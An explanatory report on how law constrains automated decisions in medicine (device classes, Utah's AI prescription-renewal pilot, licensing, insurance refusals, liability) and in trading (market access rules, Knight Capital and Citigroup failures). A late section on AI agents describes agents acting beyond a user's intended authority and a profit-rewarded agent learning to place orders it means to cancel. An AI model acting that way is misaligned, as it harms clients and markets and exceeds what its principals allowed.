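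Makers can generally certify class I software themselves. For class IIa and above, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The kidney program that an American company could sell without regulatory review would therefore need outside assessment in Europe, however clearly it showed the reasons for its output. The EU is also stricter on insulin controllers, which the FDA puts in class II. A separate EU rule puts closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment accordingly, in class III. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would move some software to lower classes. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

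Software in a high risk class may still report some results without a clinician's approval. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained class IIb certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal. It leaves all the others to a radiologist, as it is not permitted to diagnose disease.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. This comparison favours the software, because radiologists may leave out findings that do not matter to the patient's doctor. The software could have reported 28% of the normal images without a radiologist, or 7.8% of all the images. It was set cautiously, and a hospital that wanted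 to save more work would have to accept more missed abnormalities.

### Generative AI and the FDA's plans

Each of these autonomous devices can produce only a narrow range of outputs, such as one of two eye test results or a dose of insulin. Generative AI can produce almost any text, which makes it much harder to test and to confine to an intended use.

One solution is to keep the generative part of the software out of the medical decision. UpDoc is an app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that its developer describes it as the first cleared software device to use large language models that talk to patients. According to the FDA, a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. UpDoc then calculates instructions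 within that plan, much as a nurse would follow a standing order.

UpDoc's change control plan lets the company add languages, new insulin products and other ways of entering data, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The FDA's summary lists tests of the software and of whether people could use it safely, but no clinical study. The lack of a clinical study is easier to accept for fixed calculations than it would be for a language model that chose the doses.

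A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The agency may not count devices with this design as generative AI-enabled, because the language model only handles the conversation.

Companies are already seeking permission for their software to do more. In June, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) described a tool from Aidoc that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same designation for a similar product in November. The designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company but does not permit sales.

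On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper on generative devices. It proposes to judge risk by how independently a function acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy.

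The two measures can rank the same software differently. In the examples that Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks as high-risk even though a person makes the decision. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Ranking advice this way is more realistic than treating all of it as safe because a human makes the final decision.

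Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering a test of competence modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then be checked in more realistic settings, and then be monitored in use. The comparison is limited because a doctor who passes can still lose a licence or be sued for a careless decision, while software cannot be held accountable. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, which state licensing laws also cover.

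The paper's most consequential question is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring catches them only after they have reached patients. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. Until they improve, accepting more uncertainty before sale would weaken the first check on a device without adding a reliable second one.

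A pilot scheme called TEMPO already tries a limited version of this. The FDA may let a company offer an unauthorised digital device within one Medicare payment programme if the company reports data on how the device performs. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA introduces TEMPO model as companion to CMS ACCESS model* notes that patients must use the devices in conjunction with a clinician. The agency plans to admit up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, using an AI voice. FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* states that companies should eventually seek authorisation.

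The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and changes no rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative functions are devices or how the proposed risk levels relate to the existing three device classes. The FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

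## Medical decisions reserved for licensed professionals

The FDA has cleared the SmartAdjust insulin software, but a patient still needs a prescription for it because two bodies of law apply. Under device law, regulators judge whether a product is safe and effective. Licensing law, which in the United States is mostly state law, limits who may diagnose, prescribe or treat, and it prohibits unlicensed practice even if the patient recovers.

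Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. British regulations list the professions that may prescribe, and EU rules on cross-border care recognise prescriptions only from members of regulated health professions. Software belongs to none of these professions, so even software authorised as a medical device can lack the legal power to prescribe.

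### How Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The office is part of the state's commerce department. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that the department "draws and redraws" the legal lines around who does what in medicine "all the time".

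The first medical pilot run by Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows a chatbot from the telehealth company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the chatbot to authorise renewals without giving it a licence. The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms.

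The division also promises not to enforce the rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the software, serves only as the named prescriber on the renewals and has no direct contact with the patient.

That promise is hard to reconcile with the state's public account. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and calls the licensing standards for these professionals "untouched". A patient can still sue the named doctor, but the state has given up its power to discipline doctors for lending their names to renewals they never see. The software is allowed to act under the nominal authority of a doctor who may know nothing about the patient.

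### What happens to a request

The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and pays $4. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy and marks it as coming from an AI system. If the database shows a different dose, or the case looks complicated, a Doctronic doctor takes over. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to a doctor.

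The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Most of the roughly 190 medicines on the list of drugs it may renew are routine, but the version attached to the contract included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding if a kidney problem is missed. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

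Doctors' checks become lighter in three phases. At first, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. Under the original contract, the first phase ended after 250 patients across all medicines, so 250 patients renewing blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 patients separately, and the office must approve its move out of the first phase.

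### Results and objections

About three months after Utah's pilot of Doctronic's prescription renewal software began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* describes early data in which the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor.

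Later figures look less impressive. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises state data, obtained by local journalists, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September. The two sets of figures cover different periods and may not count the same things, since some people presumably gave up or asked for a drug that was not on the list.

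Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, adds that clinicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. However, in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

The absence of adverse events proves little so far. Even 600 renewals without a serious injury would be statistically compatible with a true injury rate of about one in 200, which would be alarming for a service meant to handle routine refills. Doctors also approved renewals in advance during the first phase, so those results test the software and a doctor together. The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly wrote in a letter that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to work independently.

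In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to stop the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The members argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, so the service already met the standard of care. This reply addressed the board's concern about the first phase, but not about the later phases, which are the pilot's main purpose.

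Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, make a more specific criticism. Public documents do not show that the software has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". For example, a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, might truthfully say that she had her blood test without knowing that the result was abnormal.

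Doctronic's proposal to the state points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The fair comparison is therefore with a quick renewal by a busy doctor rather than a full appointment, but that doctor usually has the patient's record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to those records a condition of the pilot (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and the slides for the board list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

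The pilot's first 12 months ended in October. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests that the office has extended the pilot.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has gone further, and an app from Nolla Health may now issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. It can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. A mistake with acne cream is also much easier to reverse than one with a blood thinner, even if the blood thinner is only being refilled.

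### Federal law and the Healthy Technology Act

A state can suspend only its own rules. The Doctronic contract leaves all federal law in force, although the summary of the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) gives the impression that Utah waived both state and federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions about whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission first.

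Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had approached the FDA, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic has a state's permission to prescribe but no publicly known federal finding that its product is safe and effective, which is the opposite of SmartAdjust's position.

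Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) in January 2025. It would change the federal rule to count AI as a practitioner able to prescribe a drug, but only if the FDA had authorised the technology and the state had authorised it by statute to prescribe that drug. It is unclear whether a temporary agreement like Utah's would satisfy the state requirement. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

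Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright. Under one model that Utah is studying, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the system would complete a "digital residency" under state supervision, and the state's licensing division would handle continuing enforcement. Enforcement would be harder than it is with doctors, because suspending a faulty program would cut off all its patients on the same day, while suspending a doctor affects only one practice.

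### Therapy

Illinois has taken the opposite course from Utah. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

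The prohibition depends heavily on what a company claims to sell. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and it does not stop anyone from telling a general chatbot about their depression. A company can therefore try to avoid the law by calling its product a "wellness" app, while a carefully tested product that openly offers therapy is illegal. Limbic's AI voice therapist, which the FDA has admitted to its TEMPO pilot, could be illegal in Illinois, because the FDA's decision not to enforce device rules does not license anyone to practise.

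Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. It bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care, and it mostly limits therapists to using AI for administrative work. California's narrower AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that they hold a health professional's licence. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits their use of personal information. Utah's approach lets more people get help late at night, but they have to judge the quality of that help themselves when they may be least able to do so.

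### Refusing to pay for care

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Software can compare a request with the insurer's criteria in seconds, and several US rules now let software approve a request but allow only a person to refuse one.

| Rule | Who must make or review a refusal | What they must consider |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | The treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
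| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise | Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician | Existing Medicare coverage rules and the records sent with the request |

SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It also bars insurers' tools from relying solely on data about groups of patients. The law reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which could be read to include approvals, although the explicit ban on software mentions only unfavourable decisions. State insurance laws like this one generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, so many Californians insured through their jobs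 lack its protection.

Texas has since barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director who refuses a claim to exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording more directly addresses the risk that a doctor will sign whatever the software proposes, as Cigna's doctors have been accused of doing.

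Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that provides Medicare benefits, mainly to people over 65. Federal guidance from 2024 allows these plans to use algorithms but requires them to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, software may predict that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home, but the plan may not stop paying on day 17 without checking the patient's condition. Patients' families have accused UnitedHealth of ending payment in much this way, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed their breach-of-contract claims to proceed. The government proposed further rules specific to AI in late 2024 but left them out of the final version the following April, so the general requirements still apply.

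WISeR brings similar reviews to traditional Medicare, which has seldom required approval in advance. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is scheduled to run through 2031. Technology companies screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A clinician must make each refusal, but the clinician works for a company that receives a share of the money its reviews save. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, and providers can resubmit refused requests, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

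Letting software approve requests but not refuse them makes sense in insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs money but a mistaken refusal can leave a patient untreated. Utah also lets software approve prescription renewals on its own, though it is supposed to refer clinical doubts to a doctor. This is harder to defend there, because a mistaken approval can lead a patient to take the wrong drug.

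### Is the restriction worth its cost?

One reason to reserve these decisions is accountability, since a careless doctor can lose a licence and a patient knows where to complain. The other is that patients differ in ways no form covers. Nonalgorithmic reports that Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

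Reserving medical decisions for licensed professionals disadvantages people who cannot easily see one. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. The company charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, nearly ten times the price of an automated prescription renewal. People who run out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment are also at risk, and no licensing board investigates that harm.

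Critics of licensing also argue that it protects doctors from competition. Professions have an interest in keeping work for themselves, and Utah already lets nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others prescribe. But the board may still be right about missing blood tests, even if licensing protects doctors. The criticism also applies less well to insurance, where the human decision rule mainly restrains companies that save money by refusing care.

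The argument for requiring a human decision is strongest when the organisation running the software can gain from a decision that harms the patient, as an insurer can by denying care. It is weakest when a stable patient needs a refill of a low-risk drug and the doctor would have approved it without reading the request. Even then, a state would need to know that the software has the information a careful doctor would check.

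### Who is liable when software is wrong

A US clinician is usually liable for negligence if the care fell below what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided and this caused the injury. Following software is not a defence if such a colleague would have spotted the mistake. A doctor who prescribes ten times the normal dose because a program recommended it will probably lose a malpractice suit if the patient is harmed. A doctor who overrides correct advice may also be liable, and needs a reason that other doctors would accept, preferably one written down at the time.

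In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they had accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than if they had rejected it. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no comparable benefit. Real juries hear far more evidence, but the result suggests that doctors have a legal reason to follow software when it recommends the usual treatment.

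The manufacturer may be liable too, if the product was defective or came with inadequate warnings. American courts often let a drug or device maker satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the information on. That reasoning works badly if no doctor sees the case. The EU's new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 will not have to prove that its maker was careless.

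Someone injured by an automated renewal in Utah could sue Doctronic and perhaps the named doctor. The state requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and the contract preserves patients' legal remedies, but those remedies may be difficult to use. The JAMA Internal Medicine paper found that Doctronic's terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. The state now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and its slides list clearer terms among the changes to the pilot. However, the contract as signed excuses Doctronic from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. Doctronic promised in its proposal to log every decision the software makes, but an injured patient might need a court order to see the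 log.

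## Controls on automated trading

Trading rules let a program choose which shares to buy, at what price and when, without a person approving each trade, as long as its orders stay within limits that people set beforehand and other software enforces. US rules on health insurance are stricter about refusals of care, which they often reserve for a clinician, though they let software approve care.

### Why nobody has to approve each order

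Speed is the main reason people do not approve each automated trade. When a program at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned in August 2012, it made about four million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Programs that work properly can be just as fast. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, has to change its prices whenever the market moves. If a person had to approve each change, faster traders could trade at the old price first, and the market maker would have to offer everyone worse prices to cover its losses.

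Some firms have a trader approve orders before they go out. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), this approval alone does not exempt a firm from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which EU law defines as involving "limited or no human intervention". If a computer has set the price, timing or size of an order, the trading is algorithmic even if a person approves it afterwards. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the rules, provided that no algorithm then carries out the trade. The briefing is not binding, but it is addressed to the national regulators who enforce the rules.

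### The US market access rule

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop an order if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
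- its price or size is outside set limits, alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it appears to duplicate another order
- it breaks a legal requirement that applies before the order goes out
- it comes from a person or account that the broker has not approved.

The rule lets each broker set its own limits, because a limit that suited a small firm would be far too low for a large bank. The words "reasonably designed" also mean that one bad order does not prove a breach. The SEC has to show that the controls themselves were inadequate.

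The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer that ran the checks itself could raise its own limits while it was losing money, though a fast-trading customer might prefer to run them because each check slightly delays its orders. The broker may assign some legal compliance checks to a customer that is also a registered broker-dealer and knows more about the end client, but it may not assign the financial limits. It remains responsible for the whole system.

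Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

### The European rules

The EU's requirements come from MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the details, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The regulation covers trading programs from their first tests onward.

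| Stage | What the firm must do | Who is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check, away from live markets, that the program behaves as intended and works under stress | Staff with the necessary technical skills |
| Sign-off | Authorise each new program or substantial update | A person designated by senior management |
| Deployment | Set limits on the instruments, trading venues, positions and orders | No particular person |
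| Checks before each order | Block abnormal prices, values and volumes, and excessive messages | Nobody, unless the firm wants to release a blocked order |
| Monitoring | Watch all algorithmic trading in real time | The trader in charge and an independent risk team |
| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | Staff with access to the control, whom compliance staff can always contact |
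| Annual self-assessment | Review the programs and controls, and test the systems at twice their recent peak volume | Risk managers write the report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it |

The firm can release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot release the order alone. The regulation also requires the trading system to shut off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

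Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must then respond "as soon as possible". A program as fast as Knight's could make more than 7,000 trades before the alert appeared. Monitoring therefore cannot replace limits on orders, though it can catch problems that the limits miss.

Kill functionality cancels orders still waiting in the market. It cannot reverse completed trades, and a faulty program might go on sending new orders. The regulation therefore separately requires firms to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market. A sudden stop could leave a firm holding shares it had bought in one market and was about to sell in another, possibly while the price fell. The firm must also be able to trace each order to a program and to a trader, desk or client, so that it can stop one faulty program without cancelling everyone's orders.

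### The people behind an algorithm

American rules also cover the people who build trading programs. FINRA, a private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, requires people to register if they are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise that work day to day. FINRA announced this requirement in a 2016 notice, which is listed on its guidance page *Market Access Rule*. To register, people must pass an exam for securities traders, so a software engineer has to learn, for example, what counts as market manipulation.

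Britain relies more on holding named individuals responsible. Regulators must approve a financial firm's most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Below that level, the firm itself must certify every year that staff in certain jobs are fit to do them. These jobs include approving the use of a trading algorithm and checking that it still complies with the rules. In 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirement from statute, which would let regulators relax it more easily.

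Personal liability gives managers a reason to ask questions before they sign, but a signature alone is weak evidence that they asked any. In March 2012 Knight Capital's chief executive signed the annual certificate under Rule 15c3-5. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was following the rule.

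### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and controlled when Power Peg stopped, but it did not test Power Peg again.

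In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders on the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the original orders were complete. The router bought and sold 397 million shares in 154 companies while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion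 of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

At the opening, senior staff saw the position growing in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which allowed Power Peg to start on those too.

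The SEC order identifies several controls that might have prevented the failure. A second technician could have found the missing code, and a procedure for handling the emails could have revealed the fault before the market opened. Both controls depend on someone noticing a problem, but an automatic limit would have worked even if nobody had. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a limit of $2 million that cut off the router should have stopped the trading within seconds. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those going in.

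The market access rule already required automatic limits linked to the firm's capital, so the failure was largely one of compliance. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders, which a useful yearly review would cover.

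### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the value into the box for the number of units, which created an order for 349 stocks worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling.

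According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The others were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss to let the order proceed. The trader overrode all the soft blocks and clicked "OK" on a final pop-up showing that $196 billion was about to go ahead.

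Hard blocks had already stopped $248 billion, and the trading system blocked another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day. While it was running, automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest after 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

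The teams monitoring the market reacted more slowly than the trader. One team had handed its work to another desk because of staff leave, and that desk did not escalate 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. A sensible limit in London would have rejected the whole order without anyone having to read a warning. It would have been more reliable than the trader's discretion because someone who has mistyped an order still thinks it is correct, and so sees a warning as something to click through, especially when it is one of 711.

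How well fixed limits work depends on the numbers people choose. Citigroup's hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which it later cut to $250 million. It had also loosened another control when markets became volatile early in the pandemic, then failed to check whether the new level was still suitable. The PRA had repeatedly given Citigroup feedback about its poor trading controls since 2018. But a limit that is too low can block legitimate trades when prices are moving fast and clients most need to trade. The people who set the limits therefore need to review them regularly.

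ESMA reviewed firms' controls after the 2022 crash. Under its briefing, firms must have hard blocks that no trader or trading desk can override. ESMA also recommends soft blocks that require active input, such as entering the order again. Value and volume limits should apply to the whole order as well as to each child order, and software should check the running total. A limit on the whole order would have caught Citigroup's mistake, and the running-total check is meant to stop loops like Knight's.

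### Trading systems that learn

A program that learns from data can change after managers have approved it. ESMA suggests that firms consider testing a program again after retraining any machine-learning part of it. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The Pentagon's rule on "substantially" changed weapons raises the same difficulty, although a trading firm can test a new version far more cheaply than an army can.

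ESMA notes that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the algorithms, and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be difficult with a large neural network. A price limit works the same way whether the order comes from a neural network or a simple formula, so it is a good safeguard when nobody fully understands the program.

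A firm that buys its trading software from another company remains responsible for it. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or end trading without the supplier's consent. The Pentagon wants similar independence from its AI suppliers.

### AI agents that exceed their authority

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 is the first to cover AI agents, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. The relevant chapter of FINRA's report, *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval and beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It suggests that firms consider how to monitor what agents can access, where to put a human in the loop, and how to record and restrict agents' actions.

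These are suggestions and do not create new legal duties. FINRA's existing rules apply to AI, including one that requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. The FCA likewise said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules, including those on senior managers, instead of writing new ones for AI. Ruppert, a FINRA executive, writes in the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokers are beginning to explore agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA calls for tighter controls on AI in its report for 2027 and again covers agents.

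FINRA's distinction between actual and intended authority matters because an AI agent's spending cap cannot capture everything the user meant. Suppose a client tells an agent to reduce her exposure to oil companies, and it sells shares she has owned for 30 years, leaving her with a large tax bill. Every order could satisfy the market access rule, which is meant to protect the broker and the market from dangerous orders rather than to stop trades a client didn't want.

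Keeping a human in the loop is more practical for an agent that manages someone's savings than for high-speed trading. The agent might trade only a few times a month, so the client or an adviser could approve each trade. They would need a better warning than Citigroup's pop-up. One sentence explaining that a sale will trigger a tax bill would be more useful than several pages of alerts.

Requiring a person to approve each order will not work for an agent that trades thousands of times a day. FINRA warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. For example, an agent rewarded only for profit might learn to place orders it intends to cancel, which misleads other traders about demand. Each order could be small and correctly priced, so limits on size and price might not stop it. EU firms must use automated surveillance to look for manipulation,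 but alerts generally need to be ready only by the start of the next trading day, when other traders may already have lost money.

The broker cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, because the law generally treats software as a tool of the person or company using it. The broker therefore has to decide whether it can restrict the agent enough to accept that responsibility.

### When every firm keeps to its limits

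Critics of firm-level controls point out that trading programs can together cause a crash even if each stays within its limits. On 6 May 2010 an American investment fund used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, which are contracts tied to the value of a share index. The algorithm set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. US share indices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A limit on the size of each firm's orders would not have revealed this interaction.

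Regulators rely mainly on circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading for everyone. US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Other rules pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far. European exchanges have their own circuit breakers, and the EU regulation requires a firm's monitoring system to alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers a circuit breaker.

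A 15-minute halt gives people time to find out what has happened and switch off a faulty program. A much shorter pause may also help. In 2010, prices began to recover after an automatic five-second halt in futures trading. The halt was too short for people to deliberate much, but it gave buyers a chance to return.

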